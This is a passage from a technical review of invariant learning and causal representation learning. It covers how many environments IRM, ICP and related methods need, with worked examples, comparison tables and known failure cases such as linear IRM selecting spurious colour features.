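The experiments show the same division. On a simulated task with fully informative features and three environments, the error was 42 percent for ERM, 45 percent for IRM and zero for the bottleneck, with or without IRM's constraint. On a task with partially informative features, every method was close to chance with three environments. With six, the error fell to 14 percent for IRM and 26 percent for the bottleneck alone.

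### Few environments but a hard computation

Even when two environments identify the invariant features, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with one spurious feature, which is a multiple of Y plus noise, and many other features. A weighted sum of a small, unknown subset of these other features predicts Y. Two environments are enough to identify this sum if the multiple differs between them. An exhaustive search can find the sum from a moderate amount of data, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

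Zhou and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can do the same, assuming that a certain kind of sparse prediction problem is hard. Related conjectures in computer science motivate this assumption, but it does not follow directly from them. The hard part is finding the few useful features among many useless ones, so adding environments of the same kind would not make the computation easier.

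## How many environments are needed to recover hidden causal variables from nonlinear data?

When features are mixed into the inputs nonlinearly, IRM has no threshold like d_s + 1. Unless the training environments roughly cover the space of possible environments, a predictor can look invariant in all of them and still rely on spurious features elsewhere. Methods that model the whole distribution of the inputs can recover n hidden causal variables from a finite number of environments. That number ranges from the order of log n to the order of n³, depending on the method's assumptions and how the environments differ.

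### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the negative result (Theorem 6.1) in the same Gaussian model as before. The model has invariant features z_c and d_s spurious features z_s, whose mean in environment e is y·μ_e. The inputs may now be any function of these features from which both z_c and z_s can be recovered. For simplicity, let all spurious variances be 1.

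The proof constructs a predictor that imitates the optimal invariant predictor wherever there are training data. Around μ_e and −μ_e, for every training environment, draw a ball of radius √(ε·d_s), where ε is a number greater than 1. The representation follows two rules:

- If z_s lies inside any of the balls, output z_c and replace z_s with zeros.
- If z_s lies outside all of them, output both z_c and z_s.

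The classifier on top is the one that training with ERM on all the features would produce. The combined predictor therefore equals the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM solution outside them.

Almost all training data lie inside the balls, because a Gaussian sample in many dimensions is rarely much farther from its mean than √d_s. The share of training data outside the balls is at most

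exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

With d_s = 100 spurious dimensions and ε = 2, a typical sample lies a distance of about 10 from its mean, and the balls have radius 14.1. The bound is then exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. With 200 spurious dimensions, the bound is about 1 in 70 billion.

IRM's penalty for this predictor is at most proportional to the square of that share. The predictor is also more accurate than the invariant one on the few training inputs where they differ, because it uses all the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM will often select it when d_s is large, and that telling the two predictors apart would take exponentially many samples. The theorem shows that a penalty very close to zero guarantees little about inputs far from the training data. This predictor might still violate IRM's exact constraint, because its penalty is not exactly zero.

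Suppose a test environment's spurious mean is 20 away from the centre of every ball. A typical test sample then lies about √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 from each centre, outside all the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly all the test data. If the test environment also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, and the ERM rule worked reasonably well in each training environment, the predictor's test error rate is at least about 97.5 percent.

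Objectives that penalize differences in error between environments also fail to rule out this predictor, because its error can vary only on the tiny share of data outside the balls.

### What covering the space would take

Unlike a linear representation, a nonlinear one has no fixed number of coefficients for the environments to determine, because it can behave differently in every region of the feature space. A new environment adds two balls to the region where the predictor has to behave well and doesn't constrain it elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the intuition about degrees of freedom is "simply wrong" here.

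To rule out such predictors, the training environments would have to place data wherever a test environment might. In the example, every possible test mean must therefore lie within about 10 of the centre of some ball, since √(10² + 10²) is 14.1. If test means can lie anywhere within 20 of the origin, comparing volumes shows that at least 2^100, or about 10^30, balls are necessary. The corresponding threshold for linear mixtures is 101 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training data did cover every possible test environment, invariance would be unnecessary, because ERM would do just as well.

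### One intervention per hidden variable

Causal representation learning is the task of recovering hidden causal variables and their graph from inputs such as pixels. It assumes that the inputs are X = f(Z), where Z consists of n hidden variables that follow a structural equation model, and the mixing function f is the same in every environment. Recovering the variables and their graph is a more ambitious goal than finding an invariant predictor, but it requires no labels.

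The order and units of hidden variables are arbitrary, and *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that no interventional data can determine them. Below, hidden variables count as identified if they are recovered up to order and scale. If the model is nonlinear, the change of scale may be too.

A single environment is never enough, because independent noise terms can always take the place of the causal variables. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example where even two environments fail:

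Z2 ← noise with variance 1

Z1 ← −Z2 + noise with variance 1

X1 = −2 · Z1 + 2 · Z2

X2 = 2 · Z1 − Z2

The inputs have the same distribution if Z1 and Z2 are independent with variance 1, X1 = −2 · Z1 + 4 · Z2, and X2 = 2 · Z1 − 3 · Z2. A second environment that lowers the noise variance of Z2 to 0.25 changes the input distribution in the same way under both models. If Z1 and Z2 were observed, this one intervention would reveal the arrow between them.

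A third environment can distinguish the two models if it randomizes Z1 (called a perfect intervention in this literature). If the randomized Z1 has variance 1, then X1 has variance 8, X2 has variance 5, and their covariance is −6. No choice of variances for Z1 and Z2 in the independent model reproduces these numbers.

Squires and colleagues prove that when both the causal model and the mixing are linear, one undisturbed environment and one perfect intervention on each hidden variable identify the graph, the mixing and the intervention targets. This means n + 1 environments are enough for n hidden variables. If each intervention affects only one variable, fewer are not enough in the worst case. Even the last hidden variable then needs its own intervention, which it would not need if the variables were observed.

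The algorithm compares the inverse covariance matrix of the inputs in each interventional environment with the one from the environment without interventions. The difference has rank 1 if the intervened variable has no parents and rank 2 otherwise, so the learner can start at the top of the causal order and work down. If the interventions are soft, the learner can recover only which variables are ancestors of which from the same number of environments. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per variable is enough even if there are more hidden variables than inputs, provided the noise is non-Gaussian.

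Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues obtain the same count for nonlinear mixing in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023). The mixing function f can be any differentiable function from which Z can be recovered, but the hidden variables must follow a linear model with Gaussian noise.

The proof compares the densities of the inputs. The density of X at a point x = f(z) is the density of Z at z, multiplied by a factor that depends only on how f stretches space there. This factor is the same in every environment, so it cancels when we compare environment e with the undisturbed environment 0:

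log p_e(x) − log p_0(x) = log p_e(z) − log p_0(z)

For example, let Z1 be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Z2 be Z1 plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If an intervention raises the mean of Z1 to 1, the difference in log density is z1 − 0.5, so someone who knew the densities could compute the value of Z1 for any image, whatever f is. If another intervention replaces Z2 with an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance 1, the difference is z1²/2 − z1·z2, and they could solve for z2 except where z1 is zero. A learner doesn't know these formulas in advance, so the proof has to show that no other model of the assumed kind produces the same densities.

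Buchholz and colleagues also show that their assumptions cannot simply be dropped:

- With n − 2 interventions, the learner cannot recover even linear mixtures of the hidden variables.
- If every intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has parents, every causal graph is compatible with the data.
- Fixing hidden variables at constant values is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear.

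The second limitation arises because the learner cannot tell hidden variables apart from the noise terms that generate them. When the variables are observed, changes in noise can identify the whole graph from three environments.

To test the approach, Buchholz and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish undisturbed images of balls from images produced under interventions on the balls' coordinates. With five balls and 25,000 images per intervention, the ten recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones.

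### Two interventions per variable when the mechanisms are unrestricted

von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumption of a linear Gaussian model, so the causal mechanisms and the mixing can be almost any smooth functions. They prove that two different perfect interventions on each hidden variable are enough. This takes 2n environments, with no need for an undisturbed one. The learner has to know n and which environments form a pair with the same target, but not what the target is.

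The pairs help because the density ratio between the two environments in each pair isolates one hidden variable. The ratio between an undisturbed environment and one with an intervention on Z2 depends on Z2 and its parents, as in the example above. With two perfect interventions on Z2, the ratio depends on Z2 alone, because the interventions remove the parents' influence and the terms for the other variables cancel.

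Two hidden variables can be recovered from three environments, one undisturbed and two that each have a perfect intervention on a different variable. This requires that the original and new mechanisms are not fine-tuned to each other. For more variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove only that two interventions per variable are sufficient. At least one per variable is necessary, as in the linear case, because linear models are a special case of theirs. They also simulated three variables with one intervention each and a known causal order. The model that fitted best generally had the right intervention targets, which suggests that the second intervention may not be needed.

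### Changing several hidden variables at once

The lower bound of n interventions applies when each intervention affects a single variable. *Beyond identifiability* reduces the number to the order of log n by fixing many hidden variables in each environment, assuming that the causal model and the mixing are both linear. A fixed variable adds no variation to the inputs, so the directions in which the inputs vary depend only on the variables left free. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) uses a similar principle.

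The following design, which meets the paper's conditions, recovers the mixing of six hidden variables from four environments.

| Environment | Fixed | Free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 2 | A, D, E | B, C, F |
| 3 | B, D, F | A, C, E |
| 4 | C, E, F | A, B, D |

The inputs vary in three directions in each of environments 3 and 4, and the only direction common to both is A's. The learner can isolate every other variable in the same way, without knowing in advance which variables were fixed. It can then recover the graph from two undisturbed environments with different noise levels, much as it can for observed variables in a linear model.

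The design works if, for any two variables, each is fixed in some environment where the other is free. For 100 hidden variables, nine interventional environments are enough, which brings the total to 11, compared with the 101 needed with single-variable interventions. No design can do better than order log n, because the lower bound of Eberhardt and colleagues applies even when the variables are observed and the targets are known.

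Less can be recovered from soft interventions on several variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares existing results, including one by Varıcı and colleagues (2024) that allows such interventions with unknown targets but requires linear mixing. That result recovers each hidden variable only up to a mixture with its ancestors, and it identifies only which variables are ancestors of which, not the full graph.

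### Environments in which every mechanism changes

Outside the laboratory, an environment may change all the mechanisms at once. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, allow this but assume linear mixing and a linear causal model whose noise terms are non-Gaussian and have different distributions. They prove that n sufficiently different environments identify the whole graph.

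Recovering n hidden variables with soft interventions on one variable at a time takes on the order of n² environments in the worst case. If a variable has k parents, the learner needs k + 1 versions of its equation with sufficiently different coefficients. Each single-variable intervention supplies a new version of only one equation, whereas an environment that changes every equation supplies one for all variables at once.

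Even when the graph is known, some of the hidden variables remain ambiguous. Suppose that Z1 causes Z2, that Z2 has no effects, and that in environment e

Z2 ← a_e · Z1 + noise

The variable Z2′ = Z2 + 3 · Z1 satisfies an equation of the same form, with coefficient a_e + 3, and a suitable change in the mixing leaves the inputs unchanged. The learner therefore cannot tell Z2 from Z2′, however many such environments it sees. In general, a hidden variable can be confused with a mixture of itself and any parent that is also a parent of all its children. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable with soft interventions, even in nonparametric models. A perfect intervention on Z2 would resolve the ambiguity, because it would make Z2 independent of Z1, while Z2′ would still depend on Z1.

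The simplest case of nonlinear mixing has no arrows between the hidden variables. Recovering them is then called nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA), and it is impossible from a single environment without further assumptions. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use several environments and, according to Jin and Syrgkanis, assume that all the distributions come from one parametric family.

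The number of environments needed follows from the ratio of densities between environments. Suppose there are n Gaussian hidden variables z_i whose means and variances change. The difference in log density between any environment and a base environment is then a weighted sum of the z_i and z_i², plus a constant. Each input therefore has 2n unknowns, and each environment other than the base gives one equation. If the environments vary enough, 2n + 1 of them determine the unknowns up to a linear transformation, and the independence of the hidden variables helps to separate one variable from another.

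If the hidden variables affect one another, more environments are needed. Draw a link between two variables if they remain dependent given all the others. According to Ng and colleagues, a theorem by Zhang and colleagues (2024) identifies these links from 2n + 1 environments plus one for each link. Without any links, this is the count for nonlinear ICA. The links have no direction, however. Ng and colleagues recover the directions as well, for hidden variables with nonlinear mechanisms and additive Gaussian noise. Their theorem requires

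3n + 3 · (number of links) + (number of triangles) − 2 · (number of variables without effects) + 1

environments, where a triangle is three variables that are all linked to one another. The additional environments give equations for the third derivatives of the log density, which reveal the variables at the end of the causal order. For a chain of three variables, the formula gives 14.

Far fewer environments may be enough in special cases. Montagna and Locatello's three-environment result also solves nonlinear ICA when the mixing is a structural equation model whose noise terms are the hidden variables. But this assumption restricts the mixing much more than the other theorems do.

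The table compares the requirements for ten hidden variables.

| Result | Mixing | Hidden variables | Changes between environments | Number for n = 10 | Proved necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear model | one perfect intervention per variable | 11 | yes, in the worst case |
| Buchholz and colleagues | nonlinear | linear Gaussian model | one perfect intervention per variable | 11 | yes, in the worst case |
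| von Kügelgen and colleagues | nonlinear | any smooth model | two perfect interventions per variable | 20 | no |
| *Beyond identifiability* | linear | linear model | several variables fixed at once | 7 | only the order, log n |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | linear | linear non-Gaussian model | all mechanisms | 10 | no |
| Nonlinear ICA | nonlinear | independent Gaussian variables | all means and variances | 21 | no |
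| Ng and colleagues | nonlinear | nonlinear model, Gaussian noise | all mechanisms | 56 for a chain, 284 if all are adjacent | no |

### Why these results do not contradict the negative one

The predictor in Theorem 6.1 would not be a valid solution in causal representation learning. Inside the balls, it discards z_s, so its output lacks the information to reproduce the inputs. A causal representation has to reproduce the inputs' exact distribution in every environment through a single invertible mixing function. A discrepancy that affects four inputs in a million is enough to reject a candidate model, but it adds almost nothing to IRM's penalty.

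Exact distributions can even identify the invariant predictor in Rosenfeld and colleagues' own model. Take the earlier example with one invariant feature of mean 0.5 and three environments with spurious means (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0.5). All variances are 1, and the labels are balanced. Let L_e(x) be the log odds of the label given the input x in environment e. Whatever the mixing function, this equals z_c + 2(μ_e·z_s), so

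(2/3) · L_1(x) − (1/3) · L_2(x) + (2/3) · L_3(x) = z_c

With these weights, the spurious means cancel, and the weighted sum equals the log odds of the optimal invariant predictor at every input. This requires d_s + 1 environments, despite the nonlinear mixing. The learner can find the weights because, among all weighted sums whose weights add up to 1, this is the only one whose mean given the label is the same in all three environments.

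Counting degrees of freedom works again here because the log odds have the same simple form everywhere under the Gaussian model. The calculation also assumes that the learner knows L_e(x) exactly, even at inputs that environment e almost never produces. Similarly, the theorems for nonlinear mixing typically assume that every combination of hidden values has positive density in every environment, so unlimited data eventually cover the whole space.

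If the mixing can be any smooth function, observations from one region do not determine it in another, so a representation learned from limited data may still fail in a test environment far from the training data. Linear mixing does not have this problem. *Beyond identifiability* proves that the error in the estimated linear mixing shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

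## What makes an environment informative?

An extra environment helps only if it rules out a wrong answer that fits all the other environments. A learner can see any number of distinct environments without finding any of Y's causes, while one well-chosen environment may reveal every cause.

### Three environments that reveal no causes

Peters and colleagues demonstrate this with the case of exact cancellation described earlier. Two variables cause Y:

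X2 ← noise

X3 ← −X2 + noise

Y ← X2 + X3 + noise

Let the three noise terms be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. One environment is undisturbed, one holds X2 at zero, and one holds X3 at zero. Each predictor has its own intervention, as in the p + 1 design of ICP's theorem, but zero is already the mean of both variables in the undisturbed environment. The last row of the table shows a possible alternative.

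| Environment | Y equals | Mean of Y | Variance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| undisturbed | noise in X3 + noise in Y | 0 | 2 |
| X2 held at 0 | noise in X3 + noise in Y | 0 | 2 |
| X3 held at 0 | noise in X2 + noise in Y | 0 | 2 |
| X3 held at 1 | 1 + noise in X2 + noise in Y | 1 | 2 |

Y has the same distribution in the first three environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test. The set {X2, X3} also passes. The two sets share no variables, so ICP identifies no causes. Other methods have the same problem if the intervention targets are unknown, because a model in which Y has no causes can produce the same three distributions. In that model, Y affects X3 in the first two environments and X2 in the third.

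More interventions on X2 would not help. Holding X2 at 5 lowers the mean of X3 by 5, and Y again stays the same. Even a thousand environments, each with a different value of X2, would not rule out the empty set. But holding X3 at 1 shifts the mean of Y to 1. ICP can find both causes from just this environment and the undisturbed one, because {X2, X3} is the only set that passes for this pair.

### Choosing which variable to disturb

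In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) derive what ICP can learn from interventions on different variables, without restricting the form of the equations. They assume that a set passes only when the causal graph guarantees that it will, which excludes cancellations. The table shows what follows from adding one intervention to undisturbed data.

| Variable disturbed | Effect on the sets that pass | What ICP learns |
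|---|---|---|
| direct cause of Y | all of them contain this cause | that it is a cause |
| indirect cause of Y | the empty set fails | possibly nothing |
| direct effect of Y | none contains this effect or its descendants | no causes |
| variable unrelated to all others | none | nothing |

Intervening on an indirect cause may reveal nothing. If A affects Y only through B, both {A} and {B} pass the invariance test after an intervention on A. The two sets share no variable, so ICP can't identify either A or B as a cause. Intervening on an effect of Y helps only methods that look for the largest invariant set.

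Gamella and Heinze-Deml use these results to choose experiments one at a time. After each experiment, they run ICP again on the sets that have passed so far. They then pick the next target at random from the variables that remain after applying one or more of these rules:

- Consider only variables in the estimated Markov blanket of Y.
- Permanently drop a variable if intervening on it did not change the distribution of Y.
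- Skip a variable for now if it belongs to fewer than half of the sets that pass. A direct or indirect cause of Y always belongs to at least half, because adding it to a set that passes gives another set that passes.

In simulations with 12 variables, the second rule worked well across sample sizes. The Markov blanket rule helped at first, but it often stopped making progress when the estimated blanket lacked a parent. When the number of experiments was not limited, choosing targets at random was the most robust option, because it depends less on earlier estimates. The second rule can wrongly drop a cause of Y, as it would with X2 after one experiment in the cancellation example.

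### Differences that are too small or too large

The cancellation is exact only because the effect of X2 on Y through X3 is −1 and its direct effect is 1. If the coefficients were drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero. Theorems that assume randomly drawn parameters can therefore ignore such cases. But an experimenter might hold a variable at its mean on purpose. Peters and colleagues exclude this case with an explicit condition.

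With limited data, an environment that differs only slightly from the others may also be uninformative. Suppose an environment holds X3 at b instead of 0, which shifts the mean of Y by b. A learner needs about 31/b² observations per environment to detect the shift with 80 percent probability in a standard test at the 5 percent level. That is about 31 observations for b = 1, 3,100 for b = 0.1 and 310,000 for b = 0.01.

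Zhou and colleagues find the same relationship for spurious features. In their regression model, each spurious feature is a multiple of Y plus noise, and γ is the largest difference between environments in any of these multiples. If the environments also differ enough in every spurious direction, the number of observations needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ². In simulations with four environments, they correctly identified 20 percent of the invariant features at γ = 0.1 and 100 percent at γ = 0.6.

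A large γ is not enough by itself, because some combination of the spurious features may still be stable across environments. If two spurious features have multiples (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) in three environments, γ is 3, but the sum of the features is stable, as it was for the same three means in the earlier classification example. Replacing the third environment with (−1, 0.5) lowers γ to 2, but every direction now varies. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measure how much the least-varied direction changes. For each direction of length 1, they add up the squared differences between all pairs of environments, and they take the smallest total. This total is 0 for the original three environments and about 1.05 after the replacement.

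One proposed measure of diversity for real data is how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, taking the median over all features. On the images of waterbirds and landbirds, this measure was 0.22 in a low-diversity version of the dataset and 0.42 in a high-diversity version. IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 74 percent in the first version to 86 percent in the second. ERM's rose more, from 68 to 84 percent, because the high-diversity version also weakened the overall correlation between bird and background. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of IRM's gain came from diversity itself.

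*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) estimates the probability that each candidate set of features is the invariant one. It analyses how quickly these probabilities concentrate as the numbers of environments and observations grow, and how that speed depends on the differences between environments.

Patel shows how much the sample size can matter when the environments stay the same. He simulated 1,000 variables, four of them causes of Y, in five environments, and first screened them down to ten candidates. With a sample size of 500, his test accepted an average of 25 of the 210 four-variable subsets of these candidates, although at most one could be correct. With 2,000, it accepted four. Even then, his method found exactly the right causes in only 38 percent of runs.

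Very large differences cause other problems. If the effect of the causes on Y levels off, a strong shift in one cause can push Y into a range where changes in the others no longer affect it. Strong shifts also reduce the overlap between environments. If the predictors nearly identify an observation's environment, the other environments contain few comparable observations, and Patel finds that some invariance tests become unreliable.

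### When the target's own mechanism changes

All these comparisons assume that the equation for Y stays the same. Take the earlier example in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, with noise variances of 10, 10 and 1. Suppose a second environment changes the effect of X1 on Y from 1 to −1. The coefficient in the regression of Y on X1 then differs between environments, so the true cause fails the invariance test. But the variance of Y is still 20 and the equation for X2 is unchanged, so the regression of Y on X2 has coefficient 0.952 in both environments.

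The sets that pass are the empty set and {X2}. ICP returns nothing, so it makes no false claim. A method that selects the largest or most accurate invariant set returns X2, which is an effect of Y. This environment is very different from the first, but it makes the answer worse.

Peters and colleagues propose a remedy for when at most V environments change the equation for Y, even if the learner doesn't know which ones. A set passes if it is invariant in at least E − V of the E environments. The set of true causes then still passes, but ruling out wrong sets takes more environments. With V = 1, a single environment that exposes a wrong set isn't enough to reject it, because the set can pass on the others. With V = 1 and only two environments, every set passes, because it has to be invariant in only one.

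### Pooling and splitting

Outside designed experiments, the learner often has to decide what counts as an environment. Lopez-Paz quotes Russo's conclusion from the social sciences that there is no "golden recipe" for this choice. Two common options are pooling existing groups of data and splitting a dataset into new groups.

Pooling environments can hide the differences between them. Suppose X1 has variance 10 in the base environment, 5 in a second and 15 in a third. Y then has variance 20, 15 and 25, so comparing the base environment with either the second or the third is enough to rule out the empty set. If we pool equal amounts of data from the second and third, X1 has variance 10 and Y has variance 20, as in the base environment. A test that compares only means and variances, like the one Peters and colleagues used for the yeast data, would then accept the empty set. A test of the whole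 distribution could still detect a difference, because a mixture of two Gaussians with different variances is not Gaussian.

Splitting the data on a variable is safe if Y does not influence that variable, as in the study of American pupils, because the direct causes of Y then still pass the test. Suppose instead that we split the base environment on Y itself, with positive values in one group and negative values in the other. Among observations with X1 = 0, the average of Y is then about 2.5 in the first group and −2.5 in the second, so the true cause fails the test even though all the data came from one unchanged mechanism. Splitting on X2 causes the same kind of distortion.

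A safe split of the data into environments can still be uninformative. Peters and colleagues prove that their error guarantee holds for such a split, but they do not establish how many of the causes it can reveal.

### Inferring environments from the data

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, let an algorithm choose the split. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

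1. Train an ordinary model with ERM.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that this model violates IRM's invariance condition as strongly as possible.
3. Train an invariant learner on the two inferred environments.

If the ordinary model relies on spurious features, the split that makes it look least stable should expose them. Creager and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label 75 percent of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test environment. Test accuracy was 14 percent for ERM, 66 percent for IRM with the original environments, and 68 percent for EIIL, which did not use those environments.

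The most informative split for a model that relies on colour puts images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. A split that depends on the label is usually unsafe, but this one does no harm because errors in colour and shape are independent, so shape still predicts the label 75 percent of the time in both environments.

The method also helped on larger datasets without environment labels. On the bird images, it raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 60 to 79 percent, while a method that was given the groups reached 85 percent. On a toxic language detection dataset with 269,038 training comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 62 to 67 percent.

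But EIIL depends on what the ordinary model has learned. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels in the digit task below 10 percent, shape became a better predictor than colour. The ordinary model then relied on shape, and EIIL failed because it looked for a split that made shape appear unstable.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can avoid this kind of problem using only pooled inputs and labels. They compare two processes, each with two equally large environments:

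- Shape determines the label with 75 percent reliability in both environments, while colour agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other.
- Colour determines the label with 85 percent reliability in both environments, while shape agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other.

In the pooled data from either process, shape agrees with the label 75 percent of the time and colour 85 percent, and their errors are independent. The two processes therefore have identical pooled distributions, so any algorithm must treat them alike, although the invariant feature is shape in one process and colour in the other. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative exists for pooled data in general. They also ran the methods on digit images from both processes.

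| Method | Test accuracy if shape is invariant | Test accuracy if colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15% | 80% |
| EIIL | 67% | 18% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66% | 85% |

EIIL therefore succeeds on the original benchmark because it correctly assumes that the strongest predictor is the spurious one. That assumption may often be reasonable for images with distracting backgrounds, but the pooled data can't confirm it.

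Lin and colleagues instead infer environments from additional information Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. Under some further assumptions, their method finds the invariant features if and only if no split based on Z changes the relation between those features and Y and, for each spurious feature, some split changes its relation to Y. They advise against using a direct cause or effect of Y as Z, because it would contain information about Y that the invariant features lack.

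They tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognize smiling, and gender is the spurious feature. When Z was one other annotation, such as whether the person looks young, worst-case accuracy was 48 percent, the same as for ERM. With seven annotations it was 67 percent, compared with 75 percent for IRM with environments based on gender. The information available for the split mattered more than the number of environments inferred, which made little difference.

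Data may also come with partial information about which observations share an environment. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns whole trajectories of a physical system to environments when even the number of environments is unknown. Each trajectory contains many observations from the same environment, information that the pooled images in Lin and colleagues' example lack. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) assumes an invariant representation to motivate diverse environments, but its guarantees don't depend on that assumption, so they don't establish that the learner has found the invariant features.

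For language models, Lopez-Paz suggests treating independent sources as environments. A model trained to predict text would learn to repeat "The capital of France is Berlin" if the sentence appeared often enough in its training corpus. But the claim would not be invariant, because encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers would contradict it. By this standard, a million copies of one web page count as one environment, so the size of a corpus is a poor guide to how many environments it contains.

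## Do learning methods find the causal answer when the environments suffice?

Even when the training environments determine the causal answer, a learning method may not find it. The practical version of IRM can select a spurious rule no matter how many environments it is trained on. Searching for an invariant set among many predictors can take too long, and fitting every training example may require a model to use spurious features. IRM has worked in experiments with known causes, but most benchmarks measure only accuracy in new environments, and ordinary training is hard to outperform on those benchmarks.

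### An objective that prefers the wrong rule

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the coloured-digit task to two bits, shape and colour. The label Y, the shape X1 and the colour X2 each equal 1 or −1, and both labels are equally likely. Shape disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, while colour disagrees with it with probability β, which varies between environments. Shape can be treated as the cause, because the same distribution arises if the shape is generated first and the label is copied from it with errors.

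Let α be 0.1, and let β be 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. The best prediction of Y from shape alone is then 0.8 · X1 in both. Kamath and colleagues prove that for any two environments with different values of β, no other rule except always predicting zero is optimal in both, given the features it uses. The proof is short because there are only four possible inputs, and a representation can only sort them into groups. The average label in a group depends on β unless the group consists of the two inputs with the same shape, or the average is zero.

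IRM in its original form would therefore find the right rule. But IRMv1 allows only a linear classifier on top of the representation, so it checks only whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would reduce the error. A rule w1 · X1 + w2 · X2 passes this check if

w1² + w2² + 2ab · w1 · w2 = a · w1 + b · w2

where a = 1 − 2α = 0.8, and b = 1 − 2β is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves

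2a · w1 · w2 = w2

If w2 is zero, w1 must be 0 or 0.8, which gives the two rules above. Otherwise w1 is 1/(2a) = 0.625, and the first equation gives w2 = ±0.331. The linear version of IRM therefore accepts two more rules, both of which use colour.

It chooses the accepted rule with the lowest training loss. The loss is half the mean squared error. The table compares that rule with the others, including in a test environment where colour usually disagrees with the label.

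| Rule | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| invariant rule | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| choice of linear IRM | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Linear IRM relies more on colour than ERM and does worse when the colours reverse. Comparing linear IRM's predictions with the average labels shows why the rule passes.

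| Input | Prediction | Average label at β = 0.2 | Average label at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape 1, colour 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| shape 1, colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The first prediction is too high and the second too low. Scaling both down would improve the first and worsen the second, and in each environment the two effects cancel. An unrestricted classifier could correct each prediction separately, and the corrections would differ between environments, which would show that the rule is not invariant.

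Adding environments does not remove the extra rules. For a given rule, the derivative in IRM's condition is a linear function of β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. The environments affect only which of the accepted rules has the lowest average loss. Linear IRM selects the spurious rule when the average β is below about 0.29, the invariant rule when it is between 0.29 and 0.71, and the rule with a negative weight on colour when it is higher. A thousand environments with β below 0.28 would therefore give the same result as two such environments.

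Strengthening the penalty makes the result worse in this example. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM and gives colour a weight of 0.246. As λ grows, the weight rises towards 0.331.

The extra rules exist only if (1 − 2α)² is greater than one half, which means α is below 0.146 or above 0.854. The original coloured-digit task, IRM's best-known success, has α = 0.25, so this failure can't occur there, and linear IRM and unrestricted IRM choose the same rule. With the usual training values of β, 0.1 and 0.2, that rule has a loss of 0.375 when β is 0.9, compared with 0.985 for ERM. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure for logistic loss when α is below 0.077.

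### More than one invariant predictor

Unrestricted IRM can also choose poorly, because several predictors may be invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two inputs, X1 and X2, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average of Y is 0.3 · X1 given X1 alone and 0.3 · X2 given X2 alone, but no rule that uses both inputs is invariant. The distribution of X2 depends on a parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3. The loss is always 0.47 for the rule based on X1, and 0.47 + 0.09θ for the rule based on X2.

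If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses X2, and adding more environments with negative θ would not change that choice. As θ approaches 1/3, the loss of the X2 rule rises to 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero. IRM has identified the invariant predictors correctly, but training loss does not reliably show which of them is safest.

In both examples, two environments are enough to determine everything that is invariant across the whole family. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments suffice for unrestricted IRM when there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities are analytic functions (locally described by power series) of the parameters that distinguish the environments. Their general theorem for linear IRM requires infinitely many environments.

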